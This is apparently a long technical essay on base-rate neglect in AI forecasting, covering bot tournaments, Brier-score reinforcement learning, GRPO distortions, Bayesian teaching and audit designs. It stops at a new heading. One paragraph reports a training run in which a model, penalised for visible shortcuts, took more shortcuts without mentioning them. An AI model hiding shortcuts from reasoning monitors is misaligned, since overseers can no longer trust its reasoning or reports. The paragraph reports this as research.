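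Looking up similar questions had somewhat more support. In the autumn survey, 34% of winners and none of the other respondents checked similar questions that had already resolved, which is a simple way to build a reference class. In the spring survey, checking similar questions or prediction markets had a correlation of 0.34 with performance, but this was not significant after correction. That survey item also counted bots that only checked market prices, which needn't involve a base rate.

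Developers' accounts conflict. In Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers*, one developer describes a library of reference classes that gives the model a base rate before it sees any news. The model can then adjust that rate, but only up to a fixed limit. The developer calls this the most effective part of the system. The limit guards against overreaction to headlines, but it prevents a correct response to decisive evidence. If the base rate is 5% and the limit is 20 percentage points, the forecast can't exceed 25% even after an official announcement that the event will happen.

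The developer does not report testing the bot without the library, and other parts of the system sometimes failed. At one point the bot ran out of money after about four questions and submitted 50% for the rest. Using the base rates in its library instead would have been free and probably more accurate.

Other developers' bots did worse after they added structure. One bot placed 20th in autumn with a fairly simple design, then fell to about 63rd after its developer added more research, mathematical adjustments and the community's forecasts. This isn't a controlled comparison either, because the questions and the competition had also changed.

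The design of a bot seems to matter. Metaculus estimates that good design is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and in spring 2026 none of its own simple bots reached the top ten, for the first time. But it is hard to tell from a bot's win which part of its design helped. Metaculus's summary of the spring winner's public description mentions news searches, screenshots of web pages and repeated forecasts, but not base rates. Metaculus declines to attribute the bot's success to any of these features. The same caution applies to the two-report bot of 2025.

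## Training models to start from the base rate

Training adjusts a model's internal parameters so that some kinds of answer become more likely, whereas a prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. One training method is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model forecasts events that have already resolved, a program scores each forecast against the outcome, and training makes reasoning that led to a good score more likely. Nobody has to explain base rates to the model, because ignoring them should lower its score.

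### Why scoring should teach base rates

Suppose an event has probability p and the model answers q. The Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the answer, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. If the model knows only that a case belongs to a group in which the event happens 10% of the time, its best answer is the base rate, 10%. The average penalty is then 0.09, compared with 0.25 for answering 50%. If the model also has evidence, its best answer is the posterior, which already includes the base rate. A reward based on the Brier score therefore penalizes base-rate neglect even if nobody tests for it.

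Other reasonable-sounding scores don't work this way. If the penalty were just the distance between the forecast and the outcome, a forecast of q for a 10% event would have an expected penalty of 0.1 + 0.8q, so the best answer would be 0%. If the model were rewarded for being on the right side of 50%, every answer below 50% would do equally well.

A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability always gives the best expected score. Small changes to a rule can remove this property. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Programmers often set a floor under that probability so that an answer of 0% can't produce an infinite penalty. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the floor makes the score improper. With a floor of 0.1%, if an event's true probability is 0.05%, a model gets a better expected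 score by answering 0%. This affects only very rare events, where base rates matter most.

### Learning one average for everything

A model can improve its training score without considering what kind of event each question is about. Suppose 35% of the training questions resolve yes, and the model's answers start out around 50%. It can improve its score quickly by lowering all its answers. If researchers then test it on questions of which only 10% resolve yes, its starting point of 35% is far too high. Without evidence, its expected Brier score is 0.15 instead of 0.09 (lower is better). Given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of yes, it answers 62% when the correct answer is 25%.

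This model has a base-rate weight of 0 because it starts from the same number whatever the base rate is. That number fits the training set, so the model would still look well calibrated on new questions from the same source, where researchers usually test calibration.

Training does reward looking for a reference class when base rates differ between questions. Suppose the 35% is the average of two equally large groups of questions, one in which 10% resolve yes and one in which 60% do. Always answering 35% scores 0.2275, while answering with each group's own rate scores 0.165. The improvement, 0.0625, is the variance of the base rates (each is 25 points from the average, and 0.25² = 0.0625). If the base rates were 30% and 40%, the improvement would be only 0.0025, so training would give the model little reward for telling the groups apart.

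The choice of training questions can also teach a model the wrong base rates. *Forecast-Dojo* takes its training events from the prediction market Polymarket and leaves out those that seem too easy, including events where the market gave the eventual outcome an average probability of about 95% or more. This filter depends on the outcome. If 100 events each trade at around 3% until shortly before they resolve, and three of them happen, the filter removes the 97 that didn't happen, because the market gave that outcome about 97%, and keeps the three that did. A model trained on the remaining events would learn that such unlikely events always happen.

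The real distortion must be much smaller, because this filter and a related one on price movements removed only 188 of 1,965 training events. But the test events passed through the same filters, so a good test score wouldn't show that the model had avoided the problem.

### A small model trained on market outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They used 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, each with news headlines from before the forecast date, and later added about 100,000 questions generated by a program. The reward was the negative Brier score. They trained the model on the questions in chronological order, using each only once because repeated passes led it to memorise the outcomes.

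The test set had 1,265 later questions. To prevent leaks, the researchers included only questions originally scheduled to close by the time they built the set, and had another model flag news that revealed the outcome. In the table, the calibration gap is the average difference between forecasts and observed frequencies.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
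| Trained with ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax and GRPO are two reinforcement-learning methods. After training, a small model performed as well as o1, which was one of the best reasoning models at the time and probably far larger. Some of the ReMax model's advantage may come from averaging seven forecasts, which usually improves a Brier score on its own.

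These results don't show whether the model learned to use base rates or only learned an average. Turtel and colleagues don't report what share of the test questions resolved yes, or how a constant forecast would have scored. If the share was r, always forecasting r would score r(1 − r), which equals the trained model's 0.190 when r is about 26%. With a lower share, the constant forecast would have beaten the model. A share below about 19% seems unlikely, because the constant forecast would then have beaten the market too. A share between 19% and 26% is possible. In one Metaculus tournament, for example, 20% of questions resolved yes.

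A betting simulation gives some reason to think that the model learned more than the average outcome. In the simulation, each model placed a hypothetical one-share bet against the market on every test question. The ReMax version made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all the ReMax version's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won about 12 percentage points more often than the prices implied. But if those markets resolved to "no" more often than their prices implied, a model that had only learned to lean towards "no" would also have made money. Knowing how many of the winning bets were on "no" would help distinguish between these explanations.

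### How a training method produced extreme forecasts

Turtel and colleagues trained a version that was far too confident before they found a method that worked. It put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, after reasoning that this was very improbable.

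The cause was probably a routine step in GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which helps keep training stable. In forecasting, this division discards information that the Brier score depends on.

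Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and a model sometimes answers 8% and sometimes 12%. If the event doesn't happen, 8% scores better by 0.008. If it does, 12% scores better by 0.072, nine times as much. Because the event fails to happen nine times as often as it happens, the two effects cancel out and the answers stay around 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. Since the event still fails to happen more often than it happens, training then pushes the answers down.

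Ye and colleagues derive a general formula for the distortion. For answers clustered around 10%, the formula gives a target of about 1.2%, and the target falls further as the model's answers move toward it. In log-odds, 1.2% is twice as far from 50% as 10% is, so a model that reached this target would give the base rate a weight of 2. Overweighting the base rate this much would be about as harmful as neglecting it.

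In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, removing the division reduced the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote nonsense. A version trained on the larger set of questions, with penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, gave extreme forecasts 13.1% of the time. None of these figures is right or wrong by itself, because a good forecaster should give many extreme answers if many of the questions are nearly settled.

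Ye and colleagues tested the explanation by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, with and without the division. Most of their questions have more than two possible outcomes, so their Brier score adds the squared errors for all outcomes. It runs from 0 to 2, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. When the reward was the logarithmic score, the model trained with the division had a worse Brier score than the one trained without it (0.779 versus 0.687). The two didn't differ significantly in how often their top choice was right. The division mainly worsened calibration, as the explanation predicts.

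### Agents told to take the outside view first

Turtel and colleagues gave their model the news it used, and it could not look up a frequency. *Forecast-Dojo*, from September 2026, and AlphaBet, the agent that Ye and colleagues described in October 2026, both let a model search dated news articles, read them and run Python. Both prompts instruct the agent to start from a base rate, under the heading "Set the outside view first", and to move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies.

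The prompt includes a formula for turning historical counts into a probability. If an event has happened k times in n years and t years remain, the chance of at least one more is 1 − exp(−kt/n). For an event that has happened three times in 20 years, with six months left, the formula gives about 7%.

The instruction alone doesn't guarantee good forecasts. *Forecast-Dojo* tested 12 models on 230 events with nearly the same prompt but no tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.650 (lower is better), while giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.771. Four models did worse than that, and gpt-oss-120b was the worst at 0.896. All 12 improved when they had access to research.

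*Forecast-Dojo* trained a smaller model to imitate a large Qwen3 model's searches, reasoning and forecasts on 1,028 events, without rewarding it for accuracy. On later events, the smaller model's score improved substantially, from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better), and it used its tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4. On yes-or-no questions, its score improved from 0.704 to 0.539, still worse than the 0.5 it would have earned by always answering 50%. The yes-or-no scores are rough because they come from only 40 events, but a model that had learned to start from sensible base rates should have done better.

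Ye and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air on the outcomes of the same 1,028 events, with the Brier score as the main reward. They had the agent forecast each event on several dates and scored every forecast against the eventual outcome. On the 230 test events, its score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions, it improved from 0.612 to 0.528.

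Learning how often the training questions resolved yes is unlikely to explain all of this, because the test events had about eight possible outcomes on average and only 17% were yes-or-no questions, compared with 37% in training. The gain on FutureX, a separate benchmark, is also encouraging. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.554 on the same 230 events with similar tools and no special training, so using a stronger general model can help more than training a weaker one to forecast.

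### What the trained agent knew without the news

An agent can forecast badly because it didn't find the relevant evidence or because it turned the evidence into the wrong probability, as in base-rate neglect. To separate these causes, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the agent found before training and those it found after, then gave both sets to several models that couldn't search for more. They also asked the models to forecast without any articles, telling them to rely on the question, its resolution criteria and "your base rates alone".

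| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Training helped the agent find slightly better articles. Every model improved by 0.011 to 0.016 when it read the second collection. When both read the same articles, the trained model outperformed the untrained one by about 0.06, so most of the improvement was in how it chose probabilities.

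The column without articles is the closest thing in these studies to a test of base rates. Training improved that score by 0.035, over half of the advantage with articles, but only brought the model from somewhat worse than equal chances (0.771) to about the same. The model seems to have become less overconfident without learning frequencies that were very useful on their own. GPT-5.6 Terra scored better, at 0.725, though its knowledge is more recent. The test is also a little unfair to an agent that had learned to look up what it didn't know.

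Another result fits better with the idea that the agent learned to use base rates. Training on several dates per event was better than training on one, by 0.072 for forecasts more than two weeks before the event closed but by only 0.017 in the last three days. Base rates should matter more in early forecasts, when there is less news. But the model might just have learned to be cautious early on, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether its early forecasts were close to the historical rate for each kind of event or just spread more evenly over the outcomes.

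Neither study shows what the outside-view instruction contributed, because every model had it both before and after training. Training might have taught the model to follow the instruction properly, or it might have improved the forecasts in unrelated ways. Comparing trained and untrained models, each with and without the instruction, would settle this. Turtel and colleagues also got better forecasts and don't mention any such instruction, so outcome training probably doesn't depend on it.

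Ye and colleagues compare training with a more elaborate prompt. They adapted Murphy's agent, which keeps a written record of its view, to the untrained GLM-4.5-Air. The record had to include a "base-rate anchor". This system lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.671, an improvement more than half as large as the one from training. However, it also averaged four forecasts and had other features that could have helped.

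They also trained the model with the method from OpenForecaster, an earlier project, which rewards a model's answers to news-based questions that come with a fixed set of articles. When tested as an agent, the trained model scored 0.765, worse than before its training. It searched less than the untrained model and gave a probability only for its chosen answer, and the scoring spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes. This makes it hard to tell how much worse its judgment was, but the result shows that learning to forecast under one set of conditions may not carry over to another.

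### Learning from an ideal Bayesian's guesses

Outcomes are a noisy training signal. If an event has a 10% chance, the model is trained only on whether it happened, so it needs many similar questions to learn the right probability. A teacher that could calculate the correct probability would be more efficient. Nobody can build one for elections or wars, but it is possible for a small enough world.

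*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight-booking game. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, then learns which one the simulated user prefers. The 624 types of user differ in how much they care about departure time, flight length, number of stops and price. An ideal Bayesian assistant first treats all the types as equally likely, then updates their probabilities after each round.

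The researchers fine-tuned three small models from 2024 on either conversations in which the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted or the ideal assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially early on. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model chose the right flight after one round and after five.

| Model | Before training | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
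|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The ideal assistant scored 58% and 81%. Before training, the models did little better than picking at random and learned almost nothing from four more choices. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor having them play 30 rounds helped much.

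The models learned more from the Bayesian guesses, even though some were wrong, than from the right answers. After one round, nobody can know everything a user cares about, so training on the right answer trains the model to give an answer that the conversation doesn't support. The Bayesian guess is always the most reasonable conclusion from what the user has done so far. Qiu and colleagues had expected the guesses to help models stay uncertain and keep updating, and the larger improvement between rounds is consistent with this.

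The gain carried over to recommending hotels and to a shopping task with real products that is too complex for an exact Bayesian assistant. This transfer is useful, but all three tasks involve working out one person's tastes from their choices, not estimating the probability of a disease or an election result. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines the same flight models' beliefs as well as their choices.

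The main limitation for studying base rates is that the ideal assistant used as the teacher started by treating every type of user as equally likely. The models learned to use evidence, but they had no uneven base rate to neglect. Qiu and colleagues report that teachers with other priors worked about as well. This could be because a few of the user's choices soon outweigh the prior, or because the models never learned the prior from their teacher.

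A small change would make the game test whether models use base rates. Suppose business travellers who want short flights make up 90% of users in one version and 10% in another. A model should then make different recommendations in the two versions, both before a user has made any choice and after one ambiguous choice. If researchers stated the share in the prompt and varied it, they could also see whether a trained model responds to a new base rate or keeps using the one it learned in training.

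### Does preference training cause neglect?

Most chatbots also go through preference training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and the chatbot is trained to give more answers like the preferred ones. Li and Rui conjecture that this training led the models they tested to rely on descriptions and underweight base rates, because it rewards attention to what sets a case apart more than attention to frequencies. For example, someone comparing two assessments of Jason might well prefer the one that discusses his love of coding to the one that emphasizes that only 25 of the 100 professors are computer scientists.

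The conjecture is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Li and Rui compared chatbots with each other, not with versions of the same models from before preference training. The models could equally have learned the habit from human writing, which is full of stories in which the telling detail turns out to matter. And GPT-4o used the base rate when asked to "compute" its answer, so if preference training was responsible, it left the model able to do the calculation.

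The flight experiments offer some indirect evidence. Qiu and colleagues also tested models that had been trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions, and these did no better at the game. Preference training therefore can't explain why these models failed to learn from a user's choices. But that was a failure to use evidence, so it doesn't show where base-rate neglect comes from.

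A direct test would be to give one model Li and Rui's two Jason prompts just before and just after its preference training. Comparing a chatbot with the original text predictor would not be enough, because the model usually learns to follow instructions in between, which could itself change the answers.

Preference training can also push models toward Bayesian answers if those are the preferred ones. Qiu and colleagues got similar results when they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training. *DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for mathematics that pairs a model's correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and trains it to prefer the correct ones. A stronger model reads the mistakes and writes new problems aimed at them. In the paper's illustration, the student model compares two likelihoods and ignores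 the priors, so the stronger model writes a follow-up problem with extreme priors.

Extreme priors are a sensible choice because a model can ignore equal priors and still answer correctly, so training on problems with equal priors would reinforce neglect. The training method also needs problems that the model gets right only some of the time. If the model succeeds half the time, four attempts will include both a correct and an incorrect solution for 88% of problems. If it succeeds 99% of the time, only 4% of problems will produce such a pair. Tests of the method use general mathematics benchmarks, so it is unknown whether practice on base-rate problems raises the base-rate weight, or whether any improvement would extend to cases like Jason's, where the model has to judge the strength of the evidence itself.

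## Testing whether a stated base rate affects the answer

Developers often tell forecasting agents to start with the outside view, as in the prompts of Forecast-Dojo and AlphaBet. An agent that follows this instruction will mention a base rate in its rationale, but the base rate may not have affected the forecast. Suppose an agent writes that similar events have happened 5% of the time, then discusses a striking headline and answers 40%. The headline might justify the increase, or the agent might have answered 40% even if the base rate had been 1% or 20%. Researchers can't tell which is true by reading the rationale. Changing the base rate and asking again is a much better test, and with some models they can also look for the base rate in the model's internal activity.

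### Sixty patterns in human rationales

Rationales are still the easiest evidence to collect, and the largest study of them examined rationales written by people. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used records from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. They kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with their forecasts. GPT-4o scored each rationale for 60 reasoning patterns, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

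Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. Statistical reasoning included basic statistics and statistical models as well as base rates, so by this count at most 19% of the rationales contained a base rate.

The researchers related the patterns to accuracy using LASSO, a form of regression that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful predictors to zero. The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy over a season. The correlations were almost as high (0.16 and 0.46) for a separate set of forecasts from after GPT-4o's training data ended, so memorized outcomes alone can't explain the results.

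Statistical reasoning contributed almost nothing to the Brier score, with a coefficient of 0.001 for both single forecasts and forecasters. For single forecasts, a one-standard-deviation increase in this pattern went with a score 0.001 better, relative to other recent forecasts on the question. The coefficient for extreme confidence was −0.019. In the regression on forecasters, the coefficients were −0.036 for oversimplification and −0.027 for taking the inside view. An ordinary regression without shrinkage gave coefficients of 0.000 and −0.001 for statistical reasoning.

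This is surprising given an earlier result. In 2022, Karvetski and others built a program that detects comparison classes (reference classes) from the words in a rationale, and its score was among the best predictors of a forecaster's accuracy. In the new study, that score had a correlation of 0.28 with forecasters' accuracy, the highest of any measure that predates language models.

The two results are compatible because the 0.28 is for comparison classes on their own, while the 0.001 is what statistical reasoning adds to a regression that already includes 49 other patterns. One of those patterns is the inside view, which is nearly the opposite of using a comparison class, so its negative coefficient may already account for much of the effect of using one.

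The program's score also seems to predict a forecaster's overall accuracy better than the accuracy of a single forecast. None of the older measures had a correlation above 0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Some drop is inevitable because a single outcome involves a lot of luck, but the correlation for the combined score of the 60 patterns only fell from 0.51 to 0.19. Good forecasters apparently tend to write about comparison classes, but the forecasts in which they do so aren't much better than their others. The tournament's training recommended comparison classes along with many other good habits, which could produce this result even if comparison classes did little by themselves.

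The pattern "Forecast and Rationale Align", which records whether the forecast fits the reasons given for it, had the largest positive coefficient at both levels (0.023 and 0.046). This comes closer to measuring whether people used what they wrote. But the scores are GPT-4o's impressions, which can depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. When GPT-4o scored each pattern in a separate request instead of all 60 together, it found clear misalignment between forecast and rationale in 497 of 500 cases. Scores for statistical reasoning are probably more reliable, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly agreed on them.

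Human readers predicted accuracy less well than the 60 patterns did. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales using a checklist that began with comparison classes. Their ratings correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the pattern score on the same rationales. The ratings correlated much more strongly, at 0.62, with a measure of length that was almost unrelated to that accuracy.

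### Mentioning a base rate and using it

Even a perfect detector of base rates would show only that a response mentions one, not whether it affected the answer. A model might mention a base rate because the prompt asked for it, then judge the case by its description. It might also choose an answer first, then pick a reference class that supports it. A base rate can also affect an answer even when the response dismisses it, as with the physician who called the prevalence of a disease irrelevant and then multiplied by it.

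*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) found that web search changed models' rationales much more than their accuracy. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup with and without search. In forecasts made a day before each match, rationales written with search mentioned recent form 68 percentage points more often and betting markets or odds 60 points more often. The average Brier score improved only from 0.535 to 0.512, on a scale from 0 to 2.

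The odds may have influenced the forecasts but mostly matched what the models would have predicted without them. Or the models may have cited the odds while relying on their general knowledge of the teams. Schröder and colleagues warn that the rationales don't establish which information influenced a forecast. Their comparison does show the effect of search as a whole, because everything else stayed the same. To find the effect of the odds, they would have had to remove only the odds from the search results.

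Training can widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about Google's latest model, describes a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the written reasoning would have overestimated its success. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes while reasoning.

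Similarly, rewarding a model for mentioning base rates could teach it to include one in every rationale. A mention would then no longer help distinguish forecasts that depended on the base rate from those that didn't. This is only an analogy, since Google's example involved a penalty and a different behaviour, but it is a good reason to base the reward only on the forecast's accuracy.

### Changing the evidence to see what matters

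If a piece of information affects an estimate, removing or changing it should change the estimate. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, treat this as a condition that any reliable estimator must meet. The condition is useful when nobody can observe the true answer, but they tested it on a task with known answers. Panels of five simulated experts estimated how often an AI agent succeeds on a set of cybersecurity problems. The panels always saw other agents' success rates, while Lorenz and Fritz removed or restored the names and descriptions of the agents and problems.

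On Cybench, one of the three sets, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates was −0.22 without names or descriptions and 0.97 with them. On another set, CyberGym, it rose from −0.40 to 0.92. The negative correlations can result from panels guessing near the average of the other agents. That average is slightly lower when the agent in question is unusually good, so the guesses are slightly lower for good agents than for bad ones.

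The panels clearly used the details about each agent. But the experiment doesn't test how much weight they gave the base rate, because the other agents' success rates, the closest thing to a base rate, stayed in the prompt throughout. A correlation also can't show whether the estimates moved far enough. To test for neglect, researchers have to keep the details fixed and change the base rate by a known amount, as Li and Rui did with their factor-of-9 test.

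### A complete audit with invented numbers

An audit of this kind could ask a model to use a landlord's records to estimate the probability that a boiler will break down this winter. In an average winter, 50 of 1,000 make A boilers and 200 of 1,000 make B boilers broke down. The boiler is a randomly chosen make A, and a technician noted that it has lost pressure twice since August. The prompt states that losing pressure is an equally good warning sign in both makes.

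Suppose the model answers 14%. This is correct if such a note is three times as likely for a boiler that will break down as for one that won't. The audit works without knowing that ratio, as long as the note's strength as evidence stays the same when something else changes. The table lists the changes to make, each in a new conversation, and what should happen to the 14% answer.

| Change | Expected shift in log-odds | Expected answer | What a failure would suggest |
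|---|---|---|---|
| Raise make A's rate from 5% to 20% | +1.56 | 43% | The model neglects the base rate |
| Make the boiler a make B | +1.56 | 43% | The model doesn't match the boiler to its reference class |
| Raise make B's rate from 20% to 50% | 0 | 14% | The model reacts to figures that don't apply |
| Add a vivid but irrelevant detail | 0 | 14% | The model treats the detail as evidence |
| Add the detail and raise make A's rate to 20% | +1.56 | 43% | The detail displaces the base rate |
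| Edit the rate in the model's own reasoning from 5% to 20% | +1.56 | 43% | The written rate doesn't determine the answer |
| Add that the boiler has already broken down this winter | Very large | About 100% | The model gives the base rate too much weight |

The expected shift is the difference between the log-odds of 20% (−1.39) and those of 5% (−2.94). If the model's answer rises from 14% to 26% when make A's rate changes, its log-odds have moved by 0.77, about half the expected shift, so the base-rate weight is about 0.5. If the answer stays at 14%, the weight is 0, even if the rationale mentions the landlord's records.

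Changing the boiler's make tests whether the model picks the right base rate, because both rates are in the prompt and neither changes. A model that responds fully when make A's rate rises, but not when the boiler becomes a make B, can use a base rate but has trouble picking the right one. It might be using the first rate in the prompt or averaging the two. Raising make B's rate while the boiler is a make A would help distinguish these, since only the average would change.

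The vivid detail could be that the tenant, a retired trumpet player, once spent a winter abroad without heating and still has the blanket. This has no bearing on the boiler, so the model's answer should stay the same. If it rises from 14% to 30%, the model has mistakenly treated a story about cold as evidence of a breakdown, which isn't necessarily base-rate neglect.

To find out, the audit has to combine the detail with both base rates. Suppose the model answers 30% when make A's rate is 5% and 67% when it is 20%. The gap between these answers is still 1.56 in log-odds, so the model gives the base rate its full weight and has only overestimated the evidence. If the answers are 30% and 45%, the gap is 0.65 and the base-rate weight has fallen to about 0.4. The detail has then reduced the effect of the base rate, as Kahneman and Tversky's work would lead us to expect. Adding the detail at only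 one base rate wouldn't distinguish these cases.

### Editing the model's own reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a stated base rate affects the answer is to change it after the model writes it. The prompt should leave out the landlord's figures so that the model has to supply its own. Suppose it writes that about 5% of such boilers break down each winter. The researcher changes the 5% to 20%, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. Without the deletion, later sentences would still contain calculations based on 5%.

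Leaving the landlord's figures in the prompt would make the result hard to interpret. A model might notice that 50 in 1,000 isn't 20% and go back to the right figure. Its answer then wouldn't change, even though it would be behaving well.

Even when the prompt contains no figures, the model may not use the edited rate, so the researcher has to read the text it generates next. If that text calls 20% too high and returns to 5%, the edit has not changed the base rate the model is using. If the text doesn't correct the 20% and the answer is still 14%, the written rate probably had little effect on the answer. The researcher should also try replacing the original sentence with a paraphrase that keeps the 5%. Any change in the answer after that replacement would come from interrupting the model or from chance.

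A model could pass the test when the rate in the prompt is changed but fail when its own written reasoning is changed. Its answers would depend on base rates as they should, but the reasoning would be a poor record of how it reached those answers. That should concern anyone who relies on the reasoning to catch mistakes, though it might not matter to someone who only wants good forecasts.

Researchers can run this test only if they can edit a model's reasoning, which usually requires open weights. For other models, they can present the reasoning in a new prompt as a colleague's draft. This test is weaker because a model may treat a colleague's estimate differently from its own.

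### Controls for recognised problems

gpt-oss-120b gave the base rate its full weight in exercises on Bayes' rule, but much less when it simulated people judging a character sketch. An audit of textbook problems would therefore be poor evidence of how a model weighs a base rate when reading a tenant's file.

The best control is to present the same numbers twice. One version is a bare exercise with the base rate and the note side by side. The other is a file of several pages in which the breakdown figures are in a maintenance report, the note is in an email and the request is worded as a landlord would write it. If the base-rate weight is 1 in the exercise and 0.5 in the file, the model can do the calculation but doesn't apply it to the file. If the weight is 0.5 in both, the model probably combines the two pieces of information incorrectly. The request should avoid words such as "posterior"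 and "compute", since GPT-4o's answers to Li and Rui's questions changed greatly when the prompt contained them.

Models can also learn to shift their answers towards any percentage they see. The irrelevant rate for make B tests for this. So does the boiler that has already broken down, because its base rate no longer matters and a model that still answered 40% would be applying the rate mechanically. Without such cases, a model that gave base rates too much weight could get a perfect score.

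An ambiguous question can also cause failures. Lorenz and Fritz found a systematic gap between their simulated panels and human experts on ransomware attacks. They read the rationales and traced the gap to an ambiguity about the conditions under which the probability applied. After they clarified the question, the new estimates were consistent. In the boiler audit, a model might take "break down" to mean any fault, including ones the landlord's records don't count. Asking the model afterwards how it understood the question would be a sensible precaution.

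The test needs more scenarios than the boiler because answers vary from one conversation to the next. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. An estimate of the base-rate weight from one pair of answers, at base rates of 5% and 20%, would then have a standard error of about 0.45, so a model with a true weight of 1 could easily appear to have a weight of 0.5. With 40 scenarios, the standard error falls to about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish a weight of 1 from one of 0.8, but not from one of 0.95. The scenarios should include both common and rare outcomes, and the evidence should be weak enough to keep the correct answers well away from 0 and 100%, where rounding greatly distorts the log-odds.

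### Checks across related questions

Another way to test a model is to ask it several questions whose answers must be consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules to check such answers. One is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Another, called expected evidence, applies the law of total probability, as Potash's test did, to an event with and without some piece of evidence.

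Expected evidence is the more useful rule for studying base rates. Suppose the landlord's records also show that 16.5% of make A boilers had lost pressure by the autumn. The correct probabilities of a breakdown are 13.6% for those boilers and 3.3% for the rest, if the note has the strength assumed above. Their weighted average is

0.165 × 13.6% + 0.835 × 3.3% = 5%

which is the base rate. A model that read the note correctly but ignored the base rate would answer 75% and 39%. The average of those is 45%, nine times the rate in the records. Nobody needs to know how strong the evidence is to see that something is wrong, because the records fix what the average has to be.

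A model that answered 5% for every boiler would pass this check even though it ignored the notes. When the base rate comes from the model instead of the records, as in the version that Paleka and colleagues use, the check measures only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

They measure how serious a violation is by treating the model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the profit is about 0.01, which they set as the limit for passing. Answers of 1% and 89% give a profit of about 0.06, although their sum is also ten points away from 100%. This is useful for studying base rates, because an error of a given number of points matters more when the outcome is rare.

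Among the 2024 models tested, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Some checks, such as one on conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with the Brier score across forecasters, though others were nearly uninformative. This makes the checks attractive for evaluating forecasts on questions that won't resolve for years, and the study includes 3,000 questions about events up to 2028. But better models are probably better at many things, so the correlation doesn't show that consistency causes accuracy.

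Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts a model's answers to related questions until a bettor could no longer make a guaranteed profit from inconsistencies between them. It did better on the consistency checks it had been adjusted to pass, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. This suggests that correcting answers until they pass a check doesn't fix whatever caused the failure, though a failed check is still a useful warning.

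### Looking for the prior inside a model

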